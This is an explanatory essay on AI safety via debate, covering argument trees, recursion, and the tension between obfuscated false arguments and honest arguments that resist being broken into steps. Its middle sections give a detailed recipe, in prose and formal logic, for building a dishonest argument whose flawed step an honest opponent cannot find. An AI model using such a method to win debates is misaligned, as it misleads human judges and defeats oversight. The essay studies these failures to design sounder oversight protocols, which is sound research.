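# Holistic honest arguments and obfuscated arguments in AI debate

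## AI debate, argument trees and the question at issue

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions that are too hard for their human supervisors to answer or check. Two systems argue about a question in front of a judge who knows less than either, and training rewards the system the judge prefers. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) introduced the method in *AI safety via debate* while all three were at OpenAI. Debate is part of scalable oversight, the search for ways people can keep giving accurate feedback to AI systems that surpass them.

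AI debate is meant to address the limits of ordinary human feedback. A system can learn a task by imitating a person who can do it. When people cannot do the task but can recognize a good result, as with a robot attempting a backflip, they can rate the system's attempts instead. Neither approach helps when an answer contains a flaw too subtle for the rater to notice. A second system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might also be mistaken, and so might a criticism of that criticism. Irving and colleagues proposed having the two systems keep objecting to each other until the remaining disagreement is one that a person can settle.

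### The rules of the game

Both debaters see the question, and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum (one debater's gain is the other's loss), so neither has a reason to leave the other's false statements unchallenged. A single model can play both sides and improve by playing against itself, as the strongest Go programs did.

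In one illustration, the question is where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska debater objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali debater replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate follows this single line of objection and reply, without surveying the beaches, climates and fares of both places. A debater who abandons its line of argument halfway through to propose Hawaii should lose.

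The honest debater defends the answer it believes is correct, and the dishonest debater defends an answer it believes is wrong. The rules do not assign these roles. Irving and colleagues hoped that training would lead both sides to choose honesty, based on their claim that it is harder to lie in this game than to refute a lie. They regarded this as an empirical claim that might hold in some settings and fail in others.

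The method produces a training signal. Once a model has learned to open with answers that survive attack, its users can use its opening answer and skip the debate. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments at OpenAI, explained in an interview with Filan, the host of a podcast on AI safety research, that a single transcript proves little. A win is evidence for an answer only if the losing side was a competent critic.

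### Argument trees and recursion

The full case for an answer forms an argument tree, in which a claim divides into subclaims, and these divide again until they reach leaves that the judge can check. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) defines this structure exactly. At every branching point, a rule agreed in advance computes the answer to the claim from the answers to its subclaims, and every leaf requires one human judgement. The simplest rule is a logical "and", under which the claim holds if all its subclaims hold. Other rules, such as a majority vote, are possible.

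An argument tree with ten subclaims at each branching point and six levels of division has a million leaves, far more than a judge could read. With recursion, the judge does not need to read them all. At each level, the opponent chooses one subclaim that it considers false and the debate continues on that subclaim alone. After six choices, the debate reaches a single leaf.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the task of counting prime numbers. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 1,048,576 (2^20). The first debater states a total and a count for the lower half of the range, and subtraction gives the count for the upper half. If the total is wrong, at least one of the half-counts must be wrong too, and the opponent says which. The first debater then splits the disputed half in the same way. After twenty splits the dispute concerns one number, and the judge tests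 whether it is prime. Until then the judge only has to add and subtract. Doubling the range adds one round to the debate, and a debater who gave the true total and keeps giving true counts cannot lose, whichever halves the opponent disputes.

The procedure depends on the opponent identifying which half is wrong each time. Irving and colleagues guaranteed this in theory, for a very large class of problems, by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Real systems have limited computing power, and Li and colleagues point out that finding the flawed subclaim can take far more computation than producing the subclaims. A dishonest debater with modest computing power might therefore make an argument whose flaw an equally capable opponent cannot find.

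The one experiment that Irving and colleagues reported in 2018 did not address this difficulty. Two programs saw a handwritten digit, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only the six pixels that the programs chose to reveal. One program argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. The classifier was right 59.4 per cent of the time when shown six random pixels, and 88.9 per cent of the time with debate if the dishonest program had to commit to a false digit at the start. Without that commitment, the dishonest program did better, and the honest one won 74.4 per cent of the games. The honest program therefore had an advantage in both versions, but the programs searched ahead with full access to the judge, which made them close to ideal players, and the honest one could always see the digit it was arguing for and reveal real pieces of it.

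### A flaw the reviewer can find, and one it cannot

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical software example of debate working as intended. One debater writes a pull request (a proposed set of changes to a program) and a second reviews it. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coder traces the function step by step to argue that the value is right. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to a library (a package of ready-made code), saying that the library does not behave as the coder assumes. The coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one installed on the production system. The judge can then look up the installed version and decide without reading the pull request.

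In a variation on the example, neither debater can say where the fault lies. Both still know that the program will fail in use, because each has seen thousands of programs like it and recognises the pattern. The judge has no such experience, and there is no failed run to show. The coder divides the claim that the program works into forty subclaims, one for each module, and adds that if all forty hold, the program is correct. At least one of them must be false, but the reviewer can only guess which one to choose for recursion. If exactly one is false, the guess succeeds one time in forty. If the coder then divides the chosen module into forty parts, the chance of ending at the faulty part is one in 1,600. Almost every such debate ends at a true leaf, which the judge confirms, so the coder wins even though the program does not work.

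In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe what they call obfuscated arguments, which they encountered when they had people debate physics problems. The conclusion of such an argument is false and both debaters know it, but neither can locate the error. The dishonest debater can construct one without knowing where the error is.

### The engineer who is right

Suppose an experienced engineer reviews the design of a payment system and correctly judges that it will work reliably. The design resembles others that have run for years, the edge cases have tests, the load estimates are reasonable, and the part that usually fails in such systems is unusually simple. She has perhaps twenty more reasons, some of which she would struggle to put into words. No single reason is decisive, and she would still approve the design if any one of them turned out to be wrong.

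To persuade a judge who knows no engineering, she has to break this into steps that the judge can check one at a time, and much of what convinced her is lost. She can offer only a long chain of claims about individual components, which is not how she reached her view, and a single false claim would break the chain. A decomposition-resistant argument is a sound argument that loses its force in this way, or becomes very long or fragile, when someone breaks it into steps.

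Barnes and Christiano think that such cases are common. In their view, experts are justified in being 90 per cent confident far more often than they can write out, in reasonable time, an argument for that confidence that a layperson could verify at every step. The expert reasons with concepts that the layperson lacks, and may trust those concepts because they have worked before, without being able to derive them from anything simpler. Barnes and Christiano had watched many debates, but they did not measure how common the cases are. Their view does fit what trained models are like. Barnes gave Filan the example of a model that relies on a rule of thumb because the rule worked on all its training data. To check that claim inside a debate, someone would have to go back through the data, and do so again whenever a similar question came up.

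Part of the problem was already apparent in 2018, when Irving and colleagues proposed rules under which a debater can win by exposing a flaw in one of its opponent's arguments, even if the opponent gave several. This keeps debates short, but it puts the engineer at a disadvantage, since her opponent need only find the weakest of her two dozen reasons. Irving and colleagues suggested having debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that a weak point is open to attack only if the debater has overstated their confidence in it. They added that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge and that the idea would need experiments. They also considered letting one debater summarise all the evidence while the other challenges any part of the summary. They wrote that this works perfectly when the considerations combine by something as simple as addition, but they were unsure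 about other cases.

### Completeness and soundness

The coder can give steps to support a false claim about the broken program, while the engineer is right but has no specific step to point to. She would have the same difficulty arguing against a design. If she were reviewing the broken program, her experience would tell her that it was going to fail, but she would have nothing specific to show the judge.

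Completeness and soundness, two terms from the theory of computation, describe different requirements for a debate protocol, which is the set of rules for the debaters and the judge. A protocol is complete if an honest debater with a true answer can win, whatever the opponent does. It is sound if a debater with a false answer cannot reliably win, whatever it tries, against an opponent who plays honestly and well. Either property is trivial to obtain alone, since the judge can accept every claim to get completeness or reject every claim to get soundness. Li and colleagues prove soundness for each individual question, a stronger guarantee than that of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who prove it on average over many questions. For completeness, both groups require that the honest debater can find a way to divide its claim into subclaims that is robust to small errors in them.

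Obfuscated arguments threaten soundness, because the judge accepts the broken program, while decomposition-resistant arguments threaten completeness, because the judge may reject the good design. The obvious remedy for either problem makes the other worse. If the judge requires a critic to name the faulty step, the engineer's design is safe from vague objections, but so is the broken program. If the judge accepts the bare claim that there is an error somewhere, an honest reviewer can stop the broken program, but a dishonest reviewer can use the same objection to stop the good design.

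Training teaches models to lie well if false claims win, whereas if true claims lose, it teaches them to give only answers they can break down for a judge, and supervisors can't use the rest of the models' knowledge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prefer the second failure, and their protocol deliberately rejects some true arguments because it cannot distinguish them from false ones of the same form. That is a defensible choice for a safety method, though how much it gives up depends on how many true answers are like the engineer's.

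Researchers disagree about whether any set of rules lets the honest debater win in both situations. Barnes and Christiano concluded that the judge cannot tell the two cases apart, because nearly every step that anyone checks in either case is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hold that the honest debater need not find the flaw, because it can assign reasonable probabilities to the subclaims and leave its opponent to show which probability is wrong. A more hopeful view is that most sound arguments, including the engineer's, can take a robust form in which a few mistakes among many pieces of evidence do not overturn the conclusion. One could also hold that a judge may reject a whole argument because it is of an untrustworthy kind, even if no one has identified a faulty step.

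## How a false answer is split into steps whose error nobody can find

In 2019 and 2020 a team at OpenAI had people act out AI debates, with people who understood physics in place of the models and people who did not as judges. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare a model to a physicist whom a layperson pays according to how good the answers look. The physicist then has an incentive to give lazy and wrong answers that look good. Rules that got human experts to give a layperson correct answers might suggest similar rules for training a model. If the team could not find such rules, training a model that knows more than its supervisors would probably be hard too.

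The team wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90 per cent of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require careful understanding but little mathematics. In one puzzle, the reader has to work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts.

Barnes and Christiano report that the people they recruited online often judged badly, partly because they were not paying attention. They therefore required judges to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and to get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debate questions would still be hard for the judges.

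Many of the early problems had nothing to do with hidden errors. In free-text debates the dishonest debater could ignore an awkward question or pretend not to understand it. The team responded with a fixed format, in which each side made two to four short claims, raised objections to the other side's claims, and continued on one disputed point. The dishonest debater then turned to ambiguity. In the iceberg debates, "the iceberg" could mean the ice and the air inside it in one part of the argument and the ice alone in another. The remedy was cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of its opponent saved at the moment the opponent made a statement. The copy does not know which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it cannot choose the more convenient meaning. (Human debaters had to make do with a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate.)

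One dishonest strategy still worked after these repairs. Barnes and Christiano could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying, and they drew several as trees, including arguments about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Each node is a question with its dishonest answer, and the answers below a node are supposed to imply the answer at that node. An error can be an answer that does not follow from the ones below it, or one that is plainly worse than the honest answer. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the error without examining every node. At the early branching points, they could not tell which half of the tree contained it.

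Irving and others had recognised years earlier that debate might fail where the honest debater's best move was too hard to compute. The new observation was that people could often create this situation in ordinary language, on questions about floating ice. The evidence is informal. Barnes and Christiano do not report how often their trees misled judges, and they had not systematically shown the trees to other experts, who might have found the errors. Barnes told Filan that the team had written and reviewed a number of these arguments and concluded that a person could get good at producing them with practice, but she did not regard the effect as robustly shown by experiment. Brown-Cohen and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that obfuscation is a "likely attractor state" in some settings, meaning that training may tend towards it. The project supports this only indirectly, since its debaters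 were people deliberately looking for ways to break the rules.

### Water from two pipes

A case from the 2019 work is small enough to follow in full. Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about whether one of two pipes squirts water further than the other. She was confident that without friction both squirt equally far, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side she used the Bernoulli principle, which relates the pressure in a moving fluid to its speed:

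1. Where a fluid flows faster, its pressure is lower, provided that it neither changes height nor loses energy.
2. By this principle, the pressure is higher in one pipe than in the other.
3. Higher pressure makes water squirt further.
4. Therefore one pipe squirts further than the other.

Barnes was fairly sure that this was wrong, but she could not say which step failed. The principle is standard physics, but it might not apply to these pipes, she might have misapplied it, or the link between pressure and distance might be less simple than it sounds. Her reason for rejecting the conclusion was about energy, but every step of the argument was about pressure, so her confidence in the correct answer did not help her choose a step to attack.

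The honest side could have relied on the perpetual motion argument, which is simpler and might have convinced the judge. Barnes and colleagues did not want the outcome to depend on that argument, because the judge would then have to weigh two whole arguments against each other. In subjects the judge does not understand, they expected this to work less well than having the judge decide one small claim.

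Because this argument has only four steps, a patient physicist could check them all and find the mistake. That becomes impractical when each step rests on several more, and each of those on several more again. Still, the case shows that the dishonest side doesn't need to know where the error is, since the person who wrote the argument failed to find it.

### The recipe

Barnes and Christiano describe a general method for building such arguments. The debater starts with an answer it must defend, true or false, and looks for a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim must be substantial enough that assuming it helps support the answer, even if the subclaim is false. It must also sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies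 the answer, and defends each of these statements by the same method.

The coder, defending a program that both debaters know will fail, might claim that the program's cache (its store of recently used data) behaves correctly under heavy load, and that if it does, the program works. If the program did work, the first statement would very likely be true. Since the program fails, the fault may be in the cache or somewhere else. The reviewer knows that at least one of the two statements is false but has no idea which.

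The even odds matter because uneven odds would help the reviewer choose which step to attack. The reviewer would attack the claim about the cache if the cache were obviously broken, and the step from the cache to the whole program if it were obviously sound. At 50 per cent, the reviewer can only guess, and has to guess again at the next split.

The coder does not know which statement is false either. After many splits, the coder may by luck be defending a true statement. If not, the coder has collected many false statements that the argument is allowed to assume, and with enough of those it is easy to support a false conclusion.

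### The recipe in formal logic

Barnes and Christiano also give a version in formal logic, where one can check exactly how many of the steps are false. Logicians count P ⇒ Q ("P implies Q") as false only if P is true and Q is false, so it is true whenever P is false or Q is true.

Suppose a debater has to defend a claim F that is in fact false. The debater picks some statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims:

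- (1) A
- (2) A ⇒ F

Together, (1) and (2) imply F, which is false, so at least one of them must be false. If A is true, (2) is false, because it leads from a true statement to a false one. If A is false, (1) is false and (2) is true. So exactly one of them is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

To defend (1), the debater picks another even-odds statement B and claims:

- (1.1) B ⇒ A
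- (1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A

To defend (2), the debater picks a third, C, and claims:

- (2.1) C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- (2.2) (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

In each pair, the second claim says that the first is enough to establish what the debater is defending.

Suppose first that A is true. Then (1.1) and (1.2) are both true, because each has A as its conclusion. A ⇒ F is false. If C is true, (2.1) is false because it has a true premise and a false conclusion, and (2.2) is true because its premise, (2.1), is false. If C is false, (2.1) is true, and (2.2) is false because its premise, (2.1), is true and its conclusion, A ⇒ F, is false.

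Now suppose A is false. Then A ⇒ F is true, and so are (2.1) and (2.2), because both conclude A ⇒ F. If B is true, (1.1) is false because it leads from a true statement to a false one, while (1.2) is true. If B is false, (1.1) is true and (1.2) is false.

| A | B | C | (1.1) | (1.2) | (2.1) | (2.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | either | true | true | true | **false** | true |
| true | either | false | true | true | true | **false** |
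| false | true | either | **false** | true | true | true |
| false | false | either | true | **false** | true | true |

If A, B and C are independent, each row has probability 1/4. One of the four leaves is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

The debater can repeat the second kind of split indefinitely. To defend any statement P, it picks an even-odds statement Q and claims Q ⇒ P and (Q ⇒ P) ⇒ P. If P is true, both claims are true, and if P is false, exactly one of them is false. The number of false claims at the bottom of the tree therefore stays at one however deep the tree gets. This is why the debater supports A with B ⇒ A rather than with B itself. If A were true and B false, asserting B would add a second error for the opponent to find.

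After ten levels of splitting, the tree has 1,024 leaves, one of them false. A judge who checks 20 leaves at random finds the false one about 2 per cent of the time, and would have to check 512 for an even chance. Recursion does worse because it ends at a single leaf, so the opponent has to guess correctly ten times in a row to reach the false one, which happens once in 1,024 debates. With ten more levels, the tree would have more than a million leaves, and 20 random checks would find the error about once in 52,000 attempts.

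At a leaf of the ten-level tree, the two debaters barely disagree. The dishonest debater says that the leaf is certainly true, and the honest debater, if it reports its beliefs accurately, puts the probability at 99.9 per cent. If the judge picked whichever debater gave the higher probability to the actual outcome, the dishonest debater would win 1,023 debates out of 1,024. Barnes and Christiano had already noticed that a debater who claims 99.99 per cent for something that is really 98 per cent likely will usually look better than one who gives the right figure. They therefore proposed scoring the accuracy of the probabilities and training the debaters to maximise their average score. That rule heavily penalises the dishonest debater's overconfidence when the leaf is false, but here only one debate in 1,024 ends at a false leaf.

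The derivation shows that a debater can hide one error at any depth given a supply of statements at even odds, but not that such statements are easy to find in physics or software, where they must also seem relevant and natural. For example, a judge would find it strange if a debater used (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A in an argument about an iceberg. Whether the method works outside logic depends on how well the debater can find claims like the one about the cache.

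### A number that both sides know is not prime

Someone can be sure that an error exists without being able to find it, just as they can quickly show that a number is composite (divisible by something other than 1 and itself) without finding any of its factors. If 91 were prime, dividing 2^90 by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is actually 64, so 91 is composite, but the calculation doesn't reveal its prime factors, 7 and 13. The Miller–Rabin test, a more reliable method of the same kind, works quickly for numbers with hundreds of digits. Nobody knows a comparably fast method for finding the factors of such numbers, and RSA encryption depends on that.

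Barnes and Christiano apply this to RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The honest debater says the number is composite, reports the result of a test and gives a proof that the test is correct. The dishonest debater says the number is prime. It picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X, choosing X so that the two claims look equally plausible. The honest debater knows from the test that at least one of them is false, but cannot tell which.

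Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the same strategy with more pieces. The dishonest debater divides the range into several intervals and claims that none contains a factor. When the opponent picks an interval, the dishonest debater divides it into smaller ones and makes the same claim about each. To be sure of exposing the error, the opponent must pick an interval containing a factor every time. A debater who could do that could factor the number, since the intervals would shrink until only the factor remained. For RSA-2048, this takes about a thousand halvings if one looks only for the smaller of the two primes. An opponent who guesses will almost certainly end up at a number that is not a factor, and the judge will confirm the dishonest debater's claim about it.

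Barnes and Christiano offer this as a simplified illustration and do not think it would defeat debate in practice, since the honest debater could object that the dishonest argument depends on an exceptionally hard problem. The same pattern appears whenever someone can prove that something exists but cannot produce it. Barnes and colleagues give the general case of a string of ones and zeros with some special property. The honest debater has an argument that such a string must exist, and the dishonest debater divides all possible strings into groups and denies that any group contains one.

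In Irving and colleagues' prime-counting debate, the honest debater could always tell which half of the range had the wrong count, because it could count both. Barnes and colleagues consider debaters who can count exactly only over short intervals and have to estimate over longer ones. Suppose both debaters happen to know the true total for one long interval, and the dishonest debater claims a total that is 8 too high. The dishonest debater estimates the count for each half, then adjusts both estimates by the same amount so that they add up to its false total. On average, each half is now 4 too high. If the honest debater's estimates are less precise than that, it cannot tell which half to dispute. The average excess per interval halves at every split. After ten splits, there are about eight errors among 1,024 short intervals, and a debater who has guessed at every split reaches one of them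 less than 1 per cent of the time. The argument can therefore contain several errors that are hard to find, as long as they are rare enough.

### Why the dishonest debater's ignorance protects it

Barnes and Christiano call an argument obfuscated when only a few of its steps are flawed, it is too large for anyone to find a flaw by simple searching, and neither debater knows where the flaws are. The honest debater can then say, at best, that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

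If any of these conditions fails, the honest side can easily expose the error. If a tenth of the 1,024 leaves in the logical example were false, twenty random checks would find at least one false leaf about 88 per cent of the time. If the tree had only 20 leaves, the judge could check them all. If the honest debater knew where the false leaf was, it could lead the debate there in ten moves, even with 1,024 leaves.

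The third condition helps the dishonest debater in self-play, where both debaters are copies of the same model and each knows what the other knows. A dishonest debater who does not know where the error is cannot steer the debate away from it, but its opponent does not know where the error is either. If the dishonest debater had planted the error deliberately, its opponent would know exactly where it was.

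Several of the team's repairs depend on the honest debater knowing where the error is. Under one rule, which Barnes explained to Filan, a debater loses a small part of its score each time it chooses where the debate goes next. An honest debater who knows where the error is loses points a few times, then exposes the error and gains back more than it lost. Against an obfuscated argument, the honest debater loses points at every level and nearly always arrives at a true statement. Cross-examination has a similar weakness. It catches a debater who changes its story to suit the question, but a debater making an obfuscated argument can defend the same definite steps throughout, and it believes that each small step, taken alone, is probably true.

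Making both debaters more capable would not obviously help. A stronger honest debater would find errors that a weaker one missed. But the odds in the recipe depend on what the debaters know, so an equally strong dishonest debater could choose subclaims that both were unsure about. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate may still let people verify arguments too large to follow unaided, but that those arguments may have to be small compared with the computation used to train the debaters.

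## Why a true answer may rest on no single step

The engineer who approves the payment system is right about it, but she still has to break her case into steps that a layperson can check. How much of her case she loses by doing this depends on what kind of case it is. It may be a derivation, a long conjunctive argument in which every step has to hold. It may rest on trained judgement, a feel for good designs that she never learned as a series of steps. It may be cumulative, with many modest reasons adding up. Or it may be abductive, meaning that she thinks the design is sound because that best explains everything she has seen of it. Most experts mix these kinds, but dividing them into steps damages each differently.

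### Fifty steps at 99 per cent

A derivation already consists of steps, so dividing it loses none of its content, but the judge is never completely sure of any step. Suppose a correct derivation has fifty steps and the judge, after checking, is 99 per cent sure of each. If the chances of a mistake at different steps are independent, the judge should be only about 61 per cent sure of the whole derivation (0.99^50). To be 90 per cent sure of it, the judge would have to be about 99.8 per cent sure of every step. If mistakes tend to occur together, the judge's confidence in the fifty-step derivation can rise from 61 per cent to as much as 99 per cent, and in the worst case it is 50 per cent.

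Barnes and Christiano encountered this with true answers to their physics puzzles. They drew two honest argument trees to compare with their dishonest ones, but finished neither. Each tree already had around thirty nodes with less than half of the argument written out.

At the leaves the two sides hardly differed. In the widest disagreement, one side gave a probability of nearly 100 per cent and the other 96. To favour the honest debater at such a leaf, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask. A logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes severely, gives a similar threshold. Under it, a debater who says 99.9 per cent can expect to beat one who says 96 only if the claim is at least 98.9 per cent likely to be true. The dishonest debater doesn't have to deny any leaf, because if seventeen independent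 leaves each have a probability of 96 per cent, a conclusion that needs all of them is slightly less likely than not.

The honest tree for a puzzle about three icebergs also had a weak node. Barnes and Christiano expected the honest side to lose if the judge ruled on that node, because they had not thought hard about which Wikipedia passages could support it. The honest debater would have had to rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces on an iceberg (gravity and the buoyancy of the water and the air). A true answer can therefore come with a losing step because someone laid the argument out badly. Two unfinished drafts are weak evidence about how long honest arguments have to be, and a better writer might find shorter ones. But an honest debater has to find the better layout before the debate reaches the weak step.

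### What the expert never learned as steps

An expert may see the answer to such a puzzle quickly, so it is odd that the honest tree is so large. Barnes and Christiano's explanation is that the expert's reasons are structured differently from any argument a layperson can check. Their working hypothesis is that people know things in broadly two ways, by reasoning through implications step by step and by learning from data and generalising. Debate checks the step-by step kind, so an honest debater whose belief rests on intuitions and shortcuts has to justify the shortcuts to the judge or lay out the whole argument without them.

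Either way, the layperson's version is a new argument for the same conclusion, and the expert's skill may not help much in checking it. Barnes and Christiano call an argument scrutable if its structure matches a debater's own concepts well enough that the debater would find an error in it. In the worst case, every argument a layperson can follow is inscrutable to the expert. The engineer would then be sure that the payment system works, but not that step 23 of her own written argument is correct. If her opponent said that step had a 4 per cent chance of containing an error, she might honestly have to agree.

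Barnes told Filan that a debater could in principle defend a rule of thumb it had learned in training by stating how well the rule had worked on each half of the training data and inviting its opponent to challenge either figure. This debate would have the same structure as the prime-counting one, with past examples in place of numbers. But a debater that learns efficiently keeps the rule and discards the record of where it worked. Neither side could then tell which half contained a mistake, and the honest side would be defending figures it does not know.

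She also gave a reason the problem might shrink. People may discard their reasoning after using it only because keeping it was never very useful to them. Debate rewards a model for explaining itself convincingly, so a model trained this way might learn to reason in a form it can explain. She offered this as a hope, and it would help least with knowledge the model absorbed before debate training.

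A judge can sometimes check an expert's trained judgement against her track record. If the engineer has approved 1,000 designs and 980 of them worked, her record supports her next approval, even though it includes no reasoning about the new design. This argument is different from the engineer's own reasoning, and it weakens if the new design is unlike the old ones. It also can't help the judge choose between two debaters who are copies of one model, since both have the same record.

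### Ten weak reasons

The engineer can write down the parts of cumulative evidence, and each part is easy to understand, but she loses their combined weight when she separates them.

The American philosopher Charles Peirce, in *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities* (1868), criticised the followers of Descartes for resting philosophy on a single line of inference. He wanted philosophers to copy the successful sciences and trust many arguments rather than the conclusiveness of any one. A chain is no stronger than its weakest link, he wrote, and reasoning should instead form "a cable whose fibers may be ever so slender", provided that the fibres are numerous and closely connected. A chain of inference can be even weaker than its weakest link. In the fifty-step derivation, each step is 99 per cent reliable, but the whole derivation is only 61 per cent reliable.

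The combined strength of many reasons can also be calculated. Suppose the odds that the payment system is sound start at 1 to 20, or about 5 per cent, because most new systems of its kind fail. The engineer has ten reasons for thinking it sound, and each is twice as likely to be present in a sound design as in an unsound one. If the reasons are independent, each one doubles the odds under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence.

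| Reasons the judge accepts | Odds that the design is sound | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 to 20 | 5% |
| one | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| five | 1.6 to 1 | 62% |
| nine | 26 to 1 | 96% |
| ten | 51 to 1 | 98% |

If an opponent completely discredits one of the ten reasons, the engineer's probability falls from 98 per cent to 96. Even if that reason turns out to halve the odds instead of doubling them, the probability is still 93 per cent. The opponent would have to discredit six of the ten to bring it below half. By contrast, a single false step in the fifty-step derivation leaves the conclusion without support.

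The argument is robust only when its ten reasons are taken together, but recursion shows the judge just one of them. Alone, that reason raises the probability from 5 per cent to 9. The opponent can truthfully point out that plenty of bad designs have tests for their edge cases, and can say the same of the load estimates and the unusually simple component. A judge who hears ten such correct remarks may conclude that the engineer has no evidence.

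The opponent can also make each reason seem somewhat weaker than it is. If the judge thinks each one raises the odds by 50 per cent instead of doubling them, the final probability is 74 per cent. If each raises the odds by only 30 per cent, the final probability is 41 per cent. The engineer would find it hard to refute these estimates because she has never counted how much more often sound designs have a simple core. A small bias against every reason lowers the final probability far more than losing one reason does, and the bias doesn't show at any particular leaf.

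Alleging hidden dependence is even more effective. If the ten reasons are really five reasons counted twice, the odds double only five times and the probability is 62 per cent. For instance, the stress tests and the load estimates might both use the same forecast of customer traffic, so one bad forecast would spoil both. The calculation requires the reasons to be independent once the answer is fixed, which means that good tests and good load estimates must not go together among the sound designs taken alone, or among the unsound ones. They may still go together across all designs, since careful teams produce both.

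*From the Chain to the Cable* (Haack, 2020) retells a story of Peirce's that gives a good example of independent evidence. A blind man hears one man declare that he will kill another, then hears the shot and the cry. A deaf man sees the murder. Their sensations are quite different, but they reach the same conclusion, which doesn't depend on the peculiarities of either witness. Two men standing side by side, with the same senses and the same view, would add much less to each other's testimony.

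An opponent can claim that the engineer's reasons overlap without saying which ones. Ten reasons form 45 pairs and 1,013 groups of two or more, and she cannot show the judge that every group is free of overlap. If the judge thinks there is an even chance that the ten reasons are only five, each counted twice, the probability that her answer is right drops to about 80 per cent. The judge can't ignore the objection, because a dishonest debater can present five facts as ten reasons and claim 98 per cent.

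Peirce gave an example of a probable argument that fails even though all its premises are true. A man with cholera is cold and has no perceptible pulse. A physician bleeds him, and the next morning the patient is up and about. If this is all anyone knows, it is fair evidence that bleeding helps. It becomes worthless if recoveries from cholera are often sudden and the physician has tried the treatment a hundred other times without reporting the results. A judge who checked every statement about the patient would find nothing wrong. The argument depends on there being no other relevant facts, and dividing it into steps does not make that condition easier to check.

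In the same article, Peirce maintained that a complex inference amounts in the end to a succession of simple ones. If so, even a cable can be broken into steps. The odds calculation supports this, since anyone can write the ten doublings as ten steps. But the written version must also include the weight of each reason, the claim that the reasons are independent, and the claim that nothing important is missing. A layperson can check the reasons themselves much more easily than these additions.

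Some cumulative cases have no agreed weights at all. In *Challenge and Response* (1971), the moral philosopher Carl Wellman used the name "conductive" for arguments that draw a conclusion about a case, without claiming certainty, from reasons about that case alone. In one of his examples, reproduced in *Conductive Argument*, a man is tactless and nonconformist but still morally good, because he is kind underneath and has real integrity. Dividing this argument gives four small claims. Two debaters could agree on all four and disagree only about whether the kindness and integrity outweigh the rest, and that question has no smaller parts to put before a judge. Wellman was concerned with moral beliefs, but *Two Unreceived Views about Reasoning and Argument* points out that his account applies more broadly. The engineer may approve a design despite its poor documentation and untried supplier,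 and she would have the same trouble saying why its strengths outweigh those faults.

### One explanation against another

An abductive argument compares whole explanations. Peirce, who in 1868 still called this kind of inference "hypothesis", illustrated it with a page of cipher. One character makes up about 11 per cent of the text, and the next three most common make up about 8½, 8 and 7½ per cent, close to the frequencies of e, t, a and s in English. Someone substitutes those letters and finds letters for all the other characters that make the page readable, apart from some misspellings. If the page is fairly long, this is very probably the right reading.

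The claim that the most common character in the cipher stands for e is only a guess on its own, and so is the claim that another stands for t. Readers accept the solution because one key turns the whole page into English. Peirce added that the conclusion also depends on no other solution being known, since a second key that worked as well would weaken the case for the first. A judge who looks at only one substitution can't see that the key makes the whole page readable or that no other solution is known.

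A judge who sees only one piece of a cumulative case underestimates it, but a judge who sees only one piece of an abductive argument may prefer the wrong side, whichever piece it is. Suppose that a payment system has five faults: it charges some customers twice, ends their sessions early, writes log entries out of order, runs a nightly job twice and leaves an hour out of a report. The honest debater says that one server has the wrong time. This had a 1 in 20 chance before anyone saw the faults, and a wrong clock would produce each fault half the time. The dishonest debater has a separate explanation for each fault, such as customers clicking twice. Each had a 1 in 10 chance before anyone saw the faults and would certainly produce its own fault.

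For the double charges alone, the clock explanation scores 1/20 × 1/2, or 1/40, and the rival scores 1/10, so the rival is four times as probable. The same holds for each of the other faults. For all five faults together, the clock explanation scores 1/20 × (1/2)^5, or 1/640, because the wrong clock has to have occurred only once. The dishonest debater needs five independent coincidences, which score (1/10)^5, or 1/100,000. The clock explanation is therefore about 156 times as probable as the dishonest debater's. But if the debate recursed on any one fault, the judge would correctly prefer the dishonest debater's explanation of that fault.

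Haack describes a similar historical case, the decipherment of cuneiform, the wedge-shaped script of ancient Mesopotamia and Persia. As Peirce had observed, the translations began as sheer speculation and ended up supported by a dense mesh of interlocking arguments. These arguments did not rest on a bedrock of fact. The fibres of this cable are "intimately connected" because each successful reading makes the others more credible, which the ten-reason calculation leaves out. This connection adds strength when the readings come from different inscriptions, but not when one reading was a premise of the next.

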